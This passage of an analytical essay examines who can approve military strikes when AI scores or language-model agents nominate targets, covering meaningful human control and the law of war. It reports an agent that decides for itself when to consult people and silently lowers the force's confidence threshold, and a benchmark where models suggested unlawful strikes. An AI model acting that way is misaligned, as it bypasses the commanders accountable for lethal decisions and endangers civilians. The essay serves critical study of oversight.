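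So the score never approves a strike, and the proposal satisfies the rule. A high score can still let a detection skip the analysts who might have found that the score was wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 detections, 15% of the 600 high scores and 45% of the 400 low ones were wrong. A controller that sends only the low scores to analysts uses their time well, because errors are three times as common there. However, 90 of the 270 errors are among the high scores, and these reach the final officer unreviewed. Lowrance and colleagues call that officer a failsafe, but the officer may be the first person to consider the target and has little to go on except the software's output.

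They also treat the classifier's softmax output as a probability, which is valid only if someone has calibrated it for the conditions in the field. They suggest a low tolerance in a city full of civilians and a high one when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. These suggestions conflict when troops are about to be overrun in such a city, because the commander can set only one tolerance. They do say that designers could add further inputs, such as the likelihood of collateral damage.

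Lowrance and colleagues had not yet tested the design. As a next step, they suggest a version that learns how much human involvement to require, with a reward or penalty that depends on whether people had to correct its past decisions. But people cannot correct errors they have not seen, so unless somebody also audits the unchecked targets, every unchecked error would count as a success in training.

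### A language-model agent that gives permission

A threshold is too crude for many people to mistake it for a decision-maker, but they could more easily mistake an agent built on a large language model for one. The agent takes a goal in plain language, plans the steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results, and repeats the cycle until it determines that the goal is met. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a commander who believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could search all the camera feeds, find that three of them show a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and return a probability with its reasoning. Older systems could look only for what somebody had programmed or trained them to find before the operation.

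Davidovic argues that the features that make such agents useful also take judgement away from people. An agent has initiative, so it decides when to consult a human. If it has recorded that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a certain vehicle, it may go ahead at a lower confidence than usual. For the vehicle beside the building, the agent would then no longer be applying the 0.90 threshold that the force set. Programmers can write rules about when the agent must ask a person, but if a language model interprets those rules, it also decides what they require.

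Agents also break a commander's goal into smaller ones and reorder them as events unfold. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set its own priorities for surveillance and interception, and change them when a new radar track appears. Because an agent also has memory, it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer, who then cannot tell whether the agent had relevant information or made a mistake.

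Davidovic does not think it is enough for a human to approve the strike at the end. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer handed over the evidence against him but left out his alibi, which was on video. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's omission explains why it was brought.

Her comparison proves less about machines than she suggests, because the police officer in the story is a person, and commanders have always depended on staff who choose what they see. Ekelhof estimates that those staff do most of the work of targeting. The difference is that somebody can question the officer about the alibi and discipline or prosecute him for hiding it, whereas there is nobody to question or punish when an agent leaves out the bus.

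Davidovic writes about agents that prepare the evidence. An agent that also issued the permission would go further, and the little evidence on how language models choose targets is discouraging. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 benchmark, found a significant risk that models assisting with military decisions would suggest strikes that cross legal "red lines". It also reports that every model tested chose dual-use targets, which serve civilians as well as armed forces, and that legal and moral risk depended mainly on which model was used. If such a model approved strikes, a force that changed supplier would change its targeting policy without anyone issuing a new order.

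These works contain no public evidence that an armed force has let an agent approve strikes. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have gone even in using agents to combine data. Armed forces are interested in agents, however. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which MeriTalk describes as human-supervised agents for operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) promises to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision".

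### Why a machine cannot approve

An agent could attach a page of reasons to its permission, with a paragraph each on distinction and proportionality, and the page might be better than what a tired officer would write. The case against calling this approval does not depend on the quality of the page. It runs as follows:

1. Whoever approves a strike must have the authority to permit it and must be answerable for having done so.
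2. A machine cannot answer for its acts.
3. So a machine cannot approve a strike. It can only apply an approval that a person gave.

A person is answerable when others can demand reasons from them and can blame them, remove them from command or punish them. A software agent can produce reasons on request, and an armed force can retrain or delete it, but deleting a program is a repair, not a punishment.

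This conclusion fits how people already treat machines that seem to give permission. A green traffic light lets drivers cross a junction by applying a public body's decision about when they may cross, and no one thinks the light itself has authority over them. Similarly, when software displays "approved" beside a target, the strike has been approved only if the software is applying a person's approval.

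The definition of approval matters because armed forces use approval to settle who had to be satisfied that a strike was lawful. If the word meant only whatever releases the weapon, machines could plainly give it. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law holds commanders responsible for decisions to use lethal force but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they may use AI. A commander therefore remains responsible for an automated approver's strikes without having considered any of them. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers the most pressing danger to be that commanders will treat such systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Saying that the machine approved a strike would be such a pretext.

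On this argument, a model could choose targets more accurately than any officer and still be unable to approve anything. Its accuracy would give a commander a better reason to grant a wide standing approval, and the commander would be responsible for the results.

Commanders routinely delegate the power to approve strikes to junior officers, but delegating it to software is different, even if the software makes fewer mistakes. A lieutenant who receives the power becomes answerable for using it. She can also refuse, or ask what the commander meant. When a commander hands the work to software, nobody new becomes answerable, and the people who already are answerable are further from the target.

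The objector can accept all this and propose that the commander give standing approval for "whatever the agent finds lawful and worthwhile", and answer for every strike. This is consistent with the three-step argument, but the commander could not say what they had approved. A ship's officer can describe in advance what the ship's gun may shoot at, and the operator of a small kill box can do so roughly, but this commander would need the agent's output to know which targets the approval covered.

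Davidovic reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. She requires that human judgement form part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. For these agents, she concludes, neither the developer's intent nor the commander's could sufficiently explain any outcome. That seems too strong, because an order to hunt launchers does help explain why the force struck a launcher and not a bridge. But people living beside the target would want to know why the force struck that vehicle, at that moment, next to their house, and the order does not explain this.

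Another objection is that a second machine could replace the human check. Suppose a model from a different supplier must agree before a strike goes ahead. If each model mistakes one water tanker in ten for a launcher and their errors are independent, both will misidentify only one tanker in a hundred. As with merged sources, the gain disappears if both models misidentify the same tankers. If their errors are independent, the second model could well catch more errors than a bored officer who signs everything.

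A force should use such a check, but should treat it like the protected-sites list. The second model can block a strike without anyone's authority, but when its result supports the strike, the commander has more evidence and still has to decide. People who supervise the checking software do not make that decision either. As Davidovic points out, they would be judging whether the agents perform as expected, which is a different question from whether this vehicle is a launcher and requires different training.

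She calls a final human sign-off "window-dressing" where an agent has already done the interpreting. She wants governments to rely on it less and put more effort into testing and into limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation. Many supporters of human control will dislike this conclusion, but the effort would be well spent. Dropping the sign-off would not make the agent the approver, however. Approval would instead come from whoever switched the agent on, and would cover everything it went on to attack.

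## What makes human control meaningful

An officer can have the authority to approve a strike, record the approval correctly and be accountable for it, and still have very little influence on who is attacked. People who want officers to have more than this formal role usually ask for "meaningful human control". The phrase dates from 2013, and people who use it still disagree about what it requires.

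In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was less definite. It described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its sensors alone, and that this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles appropriately. *Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British campaign group concerned with harm from weapons, compared the two statements and pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. If that is enough for "human control", the minister's promise would not rule out any weapons system.

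The group Article 36 asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the term. Article 36 (2016) later derived the requirement from two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not supply that control. The group treated "meaningful" as a placeholder, since "sufficient" or "effective" would also leave open what kind of control is required. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that there is still no generally accepted definition.

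### Three test cases

The competing definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to particular cases. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, describes a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The naval officer in ARI's scenario reads "94%" beside an attack craft and authorises the strike without time to ask what the number is based on. In a third case, a commander has studied a target for days and knows what her missile will do, but cannot recall it after launch.

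Most people would say that the commander controls the weapon, and hardly anyone would say that the person at the light does. A definition that contradicts either judgment is probably flawed. The officer is harder to classify, and of the three, her position is closest to that of someone who approves a scored target.

Article 36's original list has three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

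The person at the light takes a positive action, and a court martial could hold him accountable, but he lacks the information that the 2013 list requires. The officer lacks it too, because she does not know why the system suggested this craft. If the reasons were on a second screen that she had no time to open, she would be harder to exclude, because the 2013 list does not mention time to read the information. The 2016 version adds "timely" judgement, but mainly so that people decide before their information goes out of date. In that case, the premise about cognitive clarity is what rules her out.

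The commander meets Article 36's standard for human control. The group says that a person may need to be able to intervene if a system operates for a longer period, because people enter and leave the area and the commander's intentions may change. A two-minute flight to an isolated building leaves little time for either to happen. The group also accepts that limiting a weapon's area and time of operation is a way of controlling it. For example, an artillery shell might search for the heat of an engine and strike the first match it finds. A tractor or a school bus could also match, so the commander has to know what is inside the search area, which is easier if the area is small and the shell lands soon.

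The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) proposed stricter standards in 2014. The commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness", notice and respond to any change around the target, and have enough time to deliberate and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. The officer clearly fails to meet these standards, and so does the commander with the missile.

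Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, object that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody could ever abort a thrown rock. A standard that hardly anyone in war has ever met cannot show what autonomous weapons change. This is a good reason to reject ICRAC's wording, but a weaker reason to think that people who used catapults controlled whom they hit, since armies may have tolerated not having that control.

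Horowitz and Scharre start instead from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy, and find three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

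The person at the light fails on the first component, and Horowitz and Scharre use a version of this case as an example of human control that is not meaningful. The commander passes because a trained operator who understands a weapon's behaviour and limits can control a "fire and forget" missile by deciding when to launch it.

Whether the officer has meaningful control depends on what she knew beforehand. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, although he may have only seconds and everything he sees comes from sensors and computers. He combines the display with what he knows about the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation. An officer who had tracked the attack craft all morning, and knew that the intercepted signal came from it, could also approve the strike in three seconds and have meaningful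 control. ARI's officer has little besides the score. A score of 94% from a thoroughly tested system, which the third component calls for, is good evidence of the type of vessel, but the second component also covers the context, such as whether the crew are trying to surrender.

### Tracking and tracing

All these definitions concern what the people using the weapon know and do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) ask instead how the system as a whole behaves. The two philosophers started from the debate about free will, in which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an act if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would have stopped for a child in the road has this "guidance control" over the car, even if no child appears. Santoni de Sio and Van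 den Hoven combined this idea with Robert Nozick's notion of tracking to form two conditions for autonomous systems.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test for this by changing a fact. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher and the commander's reasons now count against firing, the strike should not go ahead. The system can pass this test whether the software or an attentive crew notices the bus.

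The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

On this account, having a person press a button when a light comes on does not settle whether human control is meaningful. If the light comes on only when a well-tested sensor detects an incoming missile, and the officer who installed the system understands it fully, the system may satisfy both conditions even though the person at the button does nothing an electrical relay could not do. If the light comes on for anything hot, the system fails the tracking condition however carefully the person presses the button.

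The officer's system probably isn't under meaningful human control. If the intercepted signal came from a different boat, the decision should change, but the software has merged the signal into the score and the officer has no time to separate them. She understands her own responsibility but not the system, so someone else has to meet the tracing condition, perhaps an engineer who has never heard of this vessel.

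On a strict reading, the commander's missile stops tracking her reasons at launch, because it will keep flying even if a bus arrives. It is more sensible to count her planning as part of the system's response. If she chose an isolated site and a short flight because she could not recall the missile, she took the possibility of a bus into account before she fired.

| Definition | The light | The score of 94% | The missile |
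|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Fails: no information | Fails: no grasp of why the system chose this target | Passes if the area and the time are limited |
| ICRAC | Fails: no awareness or deliberation | Fails: no time to deliberate | Fails: no way to abort |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Fails: no informed decision | Fails, unless she already knew enough | Passes |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | Depends on what turns the light on | Probably fails: a wrong signal would change nothing | Passes if her planning counts as part of the system |

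The tracking condition captures a part of control that the other definitions miss, namely what would have happened if the facts had been different. But it does not specify whose reasons count when the designer, the commander and the government disagree. A system can also meet the condition even if the person who signs off contributes nothing, so an armed force cannot use the condition to work out what that person needs.

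### Five conditions for the person who approves

A working list for that person can draw on all four definitions:

1. Information: she knows what the target is, why the system put it forward, who is nearby and what the weapon will do.
2. Time: she has long enough to use this information and to ask for more.
3. Competence: she understands the weapon and the software well enough to know when they are likely to be wrong.
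4. Real power to refuse: she can say no, and the strike then does not go ahead.
5. Answerability: others can demand her reasons and hold her to account.

The person at the light lacks information, and the officer lacks time. An article on self-driving cars, *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, gives similar reasons why having an operator "in the kill chain" is not enough. Such operators know too little, must decide too fast, and may be swayed by how a screen presents the information.

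ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal strike, with exceptions for defences against incoming munitions and waivers for commanders. The figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving noticeably until about seven. This supports five seconds as the time a person needs to take in a scene. It is too short for the officer to find out where the intercepted signal came from, a question ARI itself says she has no time to ask. The time she needs depends on what she has to find out, so a fixed minimum can rule out the worst cases without showing that the rest are acceptable.

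Competence is a separate condition because a person can have enough information and time and still misjudge a score. A colonel who does not know that engineers trained the detector only on vehicles without camouflage has no reason to question its score for a launcher under netting. Horowitz and Scharre address this by requiring training, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven by requiring that somebody understand the system.

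None of the definitions lists the power to refuse as a separate requirement, though ICRAC's demand for a way to abort comes close. Article 36 remarks that choosing to comply with the law has value only if one is free to choose otherwise. The power to refuse belongs on the list because, if the person at the light has orders to press the button whenever it comes on, even a complete file on every target would not give him control. An officer may also be formally allowed to refuse but unable to do so in practice, for example if her superiors treat each refusal as a failure to meet the day's quota.

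Interface design can make operators less likely to refuse a target, in a less visible way. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, imagines software that identifies lawful targets better than people do. During testing, staff keep distrusting it when a target stands near something that looks like a school bus but is not one. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the staff then accept the software's correct answers more often. Each such change may improve accuracy, but after many of them the developers have designed the display to make people agree, and Davidovic doubts that operators who agree are exercising meaningful control. Her example suggests that a force could test the finished display by showing officers wrong nominations during exercises and seeing whether they notice the errors.

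Answerability is the easiest condition to arrange, because a force can always name someone as responsible, so it is poor evidence of control by itself. Horowitz and Scharre treat it as a consequence of the other conditions, since people are responsible for what they knowingly decide to do. Punishing the officer for a strike she had no means of questioning assigns blame but does not give anyone control.

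The commander with the missile meets all five conditions without being able to recall it, so the ability to recall the weapon is not on the list. However, she cannot refuse after launch, so she must know beforehand anything that could make her want to stop. She has to know more when the flight is longer or the area is larger.

No single person has to gather all this information. Horowitz and Scharre allow a pilot who bombs a planned target to rely on the analysts and lawyers who checked it, as long as the pilot does not trust them blindly. Article 36 adds that knowledge of the objective, the weapon and the surroundings may come from many people and machines, but at some point it must come together so that somebody can make an informed judgement. If the analyst knows about the launcher, the lawyer knows about the family upstairs and the commander sees only "approved by both", all three may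 have done their jobs without anyone weighing the launcher's military value against the danger to the family.

### Control before the final approval

Several writers think this attention to the person who approves is misplaced. Ekelhof sees targeting as a process in which people negotiate and exercise control from start to finish. People choose targets over several phases, some of them far from any weapon, so she wants the debate to focus on "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons. She thinks automation may weaken human control over the process, but may also strengthen it by giving people a better picture of the battlefield.

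Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the phrase "meaningful human control". They note that UN negotiators have already moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and they think "control" is the wrong model because it implies micromanaging a machine with little autonomy. They follow Australian doctrine, which distinguishes control, a limited authority over part of what subordinates do, from command, which includes responsibility, decision-making and leadership. Many Western armed forces use "mission command", an approach with roots in the Prussian army. Under it, the commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this relationship, with adjustments, to autonomous systems.

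Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues more directly against the final check. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and one has just appeared. Striking too readily kills innocent people, while waiting too long lets an attacker through, and no person or machine can eliminate both errors. Santoro wants senior people to decide in advance, when they have time to think, how to balance these errors, and to build the answer into the system. If movement and timing are reliable enough signs to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle put them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect a tired operator to do better. He would have operators monitor the system for patterns that suggest a fault and step in when it is failing, but leave individual decisions alone. He considers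 this compatible with US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying where people must exercise it.

Davidovic reaches a similar view by considering a single case. A guard may target a man approaching a base in enemy uniform with a rocket launcher, and an automatic defence may target anyone who meets the same description. If the information is equally good, she sees no moral difference between the two and thinks the choice should depend on which works better.

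These writers are right that the choice of threshold influences the results more than the approval of individual strikes. In the earlier example of 100,000 people, moving the threshold changed the share of correct nominations from 71% to 27%. An officer who approves strikes one at a time is unlikely to affect the results that much. A force that trained its approving officers well but chose the threshold carelessly would have its priorities wrong.

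### Whether this person may be attacked

People can control a system carefully in general without deciding whether a particular person may be attacked. Suppose a government has debated and accepted the error rate at the stricter threshold in that example. It has made a decision about the list as a whole. A man on the list has a 71% chance of being a fighter, but accepting the error rate does not establish whether he has since surrendered or whose children are in the house with him.

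The group Article 36 argues that people must judge each attack, so a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgement. If a single judgement could cover a whole operation, the operation might look acceptable on balance while including many strikes that nobody could have justified individually. The group applies this requirement however well the machine performs, because its argument is about who must make the judgement.

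Santoro argues only that an operator cannot reliably correct the system under extreme time pressure and "with no more information than the system itself possesses". An operator who can turn another camera on the van, or call a patrol that has just searched it, has more information. If she has neither the time nor another source, two of the five conditions are missing. This may be a reason to hold fire, or to accept the risk openly if the van is about to reach a checkpoint, but it does not show that checking individual targets is pointless. Monitoring for patterns cannot replace these checks, because a pattern becomes visible only after several cases, when the people in the first vans are already dead.

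Davidovic's comparison is persuasive as long as her condition holds. The armed man walking towards the base is in view when the decision is made, so the description fits him at that moment, whether a guard or a computer applies it. Information of equal quality is much harder to guarantee for a description such as "changes phones often", or for a box drawn around a district in the morning and still in use at night.

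Mission command also leaves a person to judge each case, because the commander delegates that judgement to a lieutenant. When software replaces the lieutenant, no person judges the case. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

The judgement can be made before the last click. For a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles, the officer who switches it to automatic can make the judgement in advance, because a missile has no rights and there are usually few people nearby. In a planned strike, the commander at the targeting board may be the one who really considers the target, and the crew can then rely on that decision while they watch for changes. But when the target is a person, or a vehicle with people around it, somebody who meets the five conditions must have considered that specific target,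 recently enough that the facts will still be the same when the weapon arrives.

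## What the law of war asks of the person who approves

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check, as far as feasible, that the target is lawful. The Protocol does not mention software, so an officer who reads a score of 0.94 has the same duties as one who reads a scout's report.

Delegates at the conference that drafted the Protocol disagreed about whom this phrase covers. Switzerland and Austria thought the duties could apply only to higher levels of command. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that most state practice now follows a wider reading. The British military manual, for instance, includes everyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided the person has some discretion in how to carry out the attack.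 An officer who may refuse a nomination has discretion, so she has these duties even if she is the last of twenty people to handle the file.

### Four duties, and the states outside the treaty

Four duties in the Protocol bear directly on approval:

1. Verification, Article 57(2)(a)(i): attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection (as a hospital does), and that no other rule in the Protocol prohibits the attack.
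2. Doubt, Articles 50(1) and 52(3): attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. If they doubt whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not.
3. Proportionality, Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii): they may not attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
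4. Cancellation, Article 57(2)(b): they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The duty to cancel an attack also applies to people who did not plan or decide on it, such as the crew who see a bus pull up beside the launcher after the commander has signed.

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States and Israel have not. Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them. Wolf thinks the duty to verify targets is likely customary law, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law also lists proportionality and the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The United States and Israel both accept that they must take feasible precautions and respect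 proportionality.

The United States and Israel have disputed the rules on doubt. In a 1992 report on the Gulf War, the Pentagon denied that customary law requires attackers to presume an object is civilian when in doubt. It complained that the presumption shifted the burden of establishing an object's use from the defender, who controls the object, to the attacker. In its 2015 law of war manual, it rejected any legal presumption of civilian status. In the 2023 revision, it instead told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Israel has accepted the presumption for objects only where the field commander sees "significant" doubt.

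In practice the gap may be smaller than these positions suggest. Sari reports that the US manual rules out attacks based on "mere speculation" and doesn't allow someone to be targeted just for being a man of military age. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army needs thoroughly verified information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities.

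### How sure the approver must be

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this as weighing the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff, danger to troops or missed targets. Most rules of war do not allow such a comparison. For example, no state may deliberately bomb a civilian home because sparing it would bring military disadvantages. The verification rule does allow the comparison, so the same precaution may be compulsory for one system and optional for another. In Wolf's example, a change to the software would halve the number of wrong nominations but delay its use and need more computing time. The benefit is large if two nominations in ten are wrong, but if one in a hundred is wrong, the delay and extra computing time may outweigh it.

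The drafters also rejected a duty to *ensure* that every target is military, which Britain's delegate thought unrealistic. A commander who did everything feasible to verify a target but still hit a civilian water tanker has therefore not broken the verification rule.

No rule sets a numerical level of certainty, and the verbal standards that Sari collects vary widely. The Red Cross's commentary on the Protocol says that an attacker with even slight doubt must seek more information, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic in war. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief held in good faith.

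A threshold of 0.90 therefore has no legal standing. Norway's test comes closest to a number. In the earlier population of 100,000, 71% of the nominations under the stricter threshold were correct, so a typical nomination passes Norway's test. Under the loose threshold, only 27% were correct, and an attack on a typical nominee would be unlawful without further evidence. A French officer would probably need more evidence in both cases, since nearly three in ten nominations are wrong even under the stricter threshold. All of these officers need to know the actual share of correct nominations, because a score of 0.9 can mean a 16% chance of being correct, as the earlier example of unrepresentative data showed.

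Sari agrees with writers who think it is a mistake to look for a fixed level of certainty, because the level should depend on the military advantage at stake and the danger to civilians if the attacker is wrong. An attack on a launcher preparing to fire from an empty desert may be justified on weaker evidence than an attack on a man asleep in an apartment block, so a single threshold would be too strict for the launcher or too loose for the man. A force may use a threshold to choose which cases an officer sees, but she still has to judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable for each target.

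He also argues that a machine can apply the doubt rule by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. The legal question would then be whether a reasonable commander would accept that level. This is right, but the machine can respond only to doubts that affect its score. A score of 0.94 for "missile launcher" will not change when someone begins to wonder whether the building next door is a school.

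### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law, and "individuation". Individuation means confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the earlier findings refer to. Separating these steps makes it easier to see where a score can help.

| Part | What a score can support | What the approver must still do |
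|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding and labelling objects in large amounts of data | Ask for facts the model did not use, including who is nearby |
| Assessing reliability | An error rate, if testers have calibrated the scores for these conditions | Ask whether this case resembles the tests, how old the data is and whether the sources are independent |
| Legal characterisation | Evidence for a fact that matters in law, such as the type of vehicle | Decide whether the facts make this a military objective and whether any rule protects it |
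| Individuation | A match between the file and what the sensor now sees | Make sure that somebody confirms the match just before the strike and holds fire if it fails |

The approver may rely on staff for much of the right-hand column, but has to know that they have done it.

Sari bases the requirement to assess each target individually on the treaty's wording, which says attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked". Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case judgement.

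Verification continues after a target list is approved. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, a target's place on such a list must rest on current intelligence, and the force must keep reassessing it until the attack. In a planned strike, verification ends with positive identification immediately before the weapon is released, often some time after the commander has signed.

Sari then uses two configurations modelled on Israeli weapons to work out which tasks fall to people and which to a weapon that finds its own targets. The Harpy circles over an area, compares any radar signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts the attack. People decide beforehand that such radars are military objectives and set how close a match has to be. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses the match and picks out the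 individual target. Its task is narrow because the hostile signal it detects is also the feature that defines the class of targets.

The second configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Normally a pilot chooses the type of target and assigns one to each bomb. Sari imagines a more independent use, in which the weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among them. People would still make the legal characterisation in advance, and the weapon would do the same three jobs as the Harpy, but on a weaker basis, because it would rely on learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. It would also have to keep track of the chosen vehicle until impact. If it adjusted its own target profiles as well, it would be hard to tell whether it was applying a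 legal category or changing one.

In a system with sign-off, an officer can check the match herself, and the two configurations suggest that how much checking a score needs depends on what it is based on. She has fairly little to interpret when the score is based on a hostile radar signal, but much more when it is based on how often somebody changes phones, because changing phones is lawful and common.

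The International Committee of the Red Cross maintains that people must make the legal determinations themselves, and that with an autonomous weapon they must do so when they activate it. Sari objects that nobody can verify a particular target before it has been found. Taken strictly, the Committee's position would make every such weapon unlawful, but the Committee does not conclude this. Sari finds nothing in Article 57 that requires people to do the verification themselves. His reading does not settle who is responsible for verification, and that duty still belongs to those who plan or decide on an attack.

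### Precautions before the file arrives

By the time a file reaches the approver, other people have made choices she can no longer correct. Wolf argues that the verification duty covers every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake: deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing a method of sorting people, choosing the features it relies on, sorting the people, and finding the person afterwards. If the duty covered only the first, legal stage, careless work later could defeat its purpose. Wolf imagines a force that carefully establishes that one factory is a military objective, then bombs from so high that its pilots cannot tell that factory from civilian factories that look the same.

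As a first precaution, he proposes measuring how often the software's nominations are wrong. Without this figure, a commander cannot tell what a further check would achieve. If the error rate is extremely high and operators do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits outright.

Wolf separates two checks that an operator can make. In a "plausibility test", the operator looks at the proposed target and some of the data behind it, and judges whether the result looks right. In the other, the operator applies a feature that the software has not used. This is usually the better check, because it can expose errors that are invisible in the old data. For example, the stricter list contained 1,200 fighters and 490 other people. If patrol reports let operators remove half of the wrong names but also led them to remove 5% of the fighters,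 1,140 fighters and 245 others would remain, and the share of correct names would rise from 71% to 82%. The force would also lose 60 real targets and spend time on the reports. The check passes the feasibility test if removing 245 people who were wrongly listed justifies that loss and time.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge an approver by what a reasonable commander would have decided in her position, with the information available at the time. Dorsey describes this commander as trained, competent and acting in good faith. Two reasonable commanders may disagree, and either may turn out to be wrong. But the standard also covers what a commander should have known. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) applies this standard to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. It argues that analysts' reported doubts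 about old data suggest that commanders should have known of the risk.

Relying on a score can be reasonable, as can relying on a radar track without recalculating it. A reasonable officer would first want to know that somebody had measured the system's errors in similar conditions and that nothing else in the file contradicted the result. She would then use whatever time she had to check further. When a launcher is about to fire, a score of 0.94 from a well-tested system and a glance at the video may be all that is feasible, but the same score hardly justifies not looking again when the vehicle has been parked for three hours and a second drone is free.

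A score for the type of target is only a starting point for judging proportionality. Dorsey is particularly concerned about the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths below which some forces allow a strike without higher-level approval. The cut-off determines who may approve a strike, but commanders may start to treat it as the test of whether the harm is excessive. With a cut-off of five, a strike expected to kill four civilians could still be unlawful if the gain were trivial, and one expected to kill six could be lawful if it stopped a missile aimed at a city.

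*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, a 2026 book chapter, is more optimistic and predicts that AI will make indeterminate parts of targeting law more objective. That is believable for estimates of how many people are in a building, but much less so for whether civilian harm is "excessive", which remains a value judgement.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that it can then restrict, or even exclude, meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They draw on reports about Israel's use of such systems, and they challenge the common belief that the software is relatively harmless because a person still decides. Human involvement can be lost, on Dorsey's account, when software produces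 target lists so long that people under time pressure skip verification entirely, though they may still sign every file.

An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes the Israeli procedures differently. In its account, AI only gathers intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", and experts, including legal advisers, then check both the facts and the legality of an attack. If the experts do make these checks, that largely answers Dorsey and Bo. Whether they can depends on their sources and on how much time they have for each file, which is ninety seconds if a lawyer must clear forty an hour.

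Woodcock and Dorsey also warn that the standard could gradually change. If fast approval becomes normal, people may come to judge reasonableness by what a commander can do at that speed, and checks that used to be feasible will seem impractical. Courts could resist this by asking whether the commander created the time pressure. A commander facing an incoming missile has no time, but one who orders a thousand strikes in a day when fewer would do has created the shortage and should not be able to use it to justify checking less.

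### When the machine is more accurate

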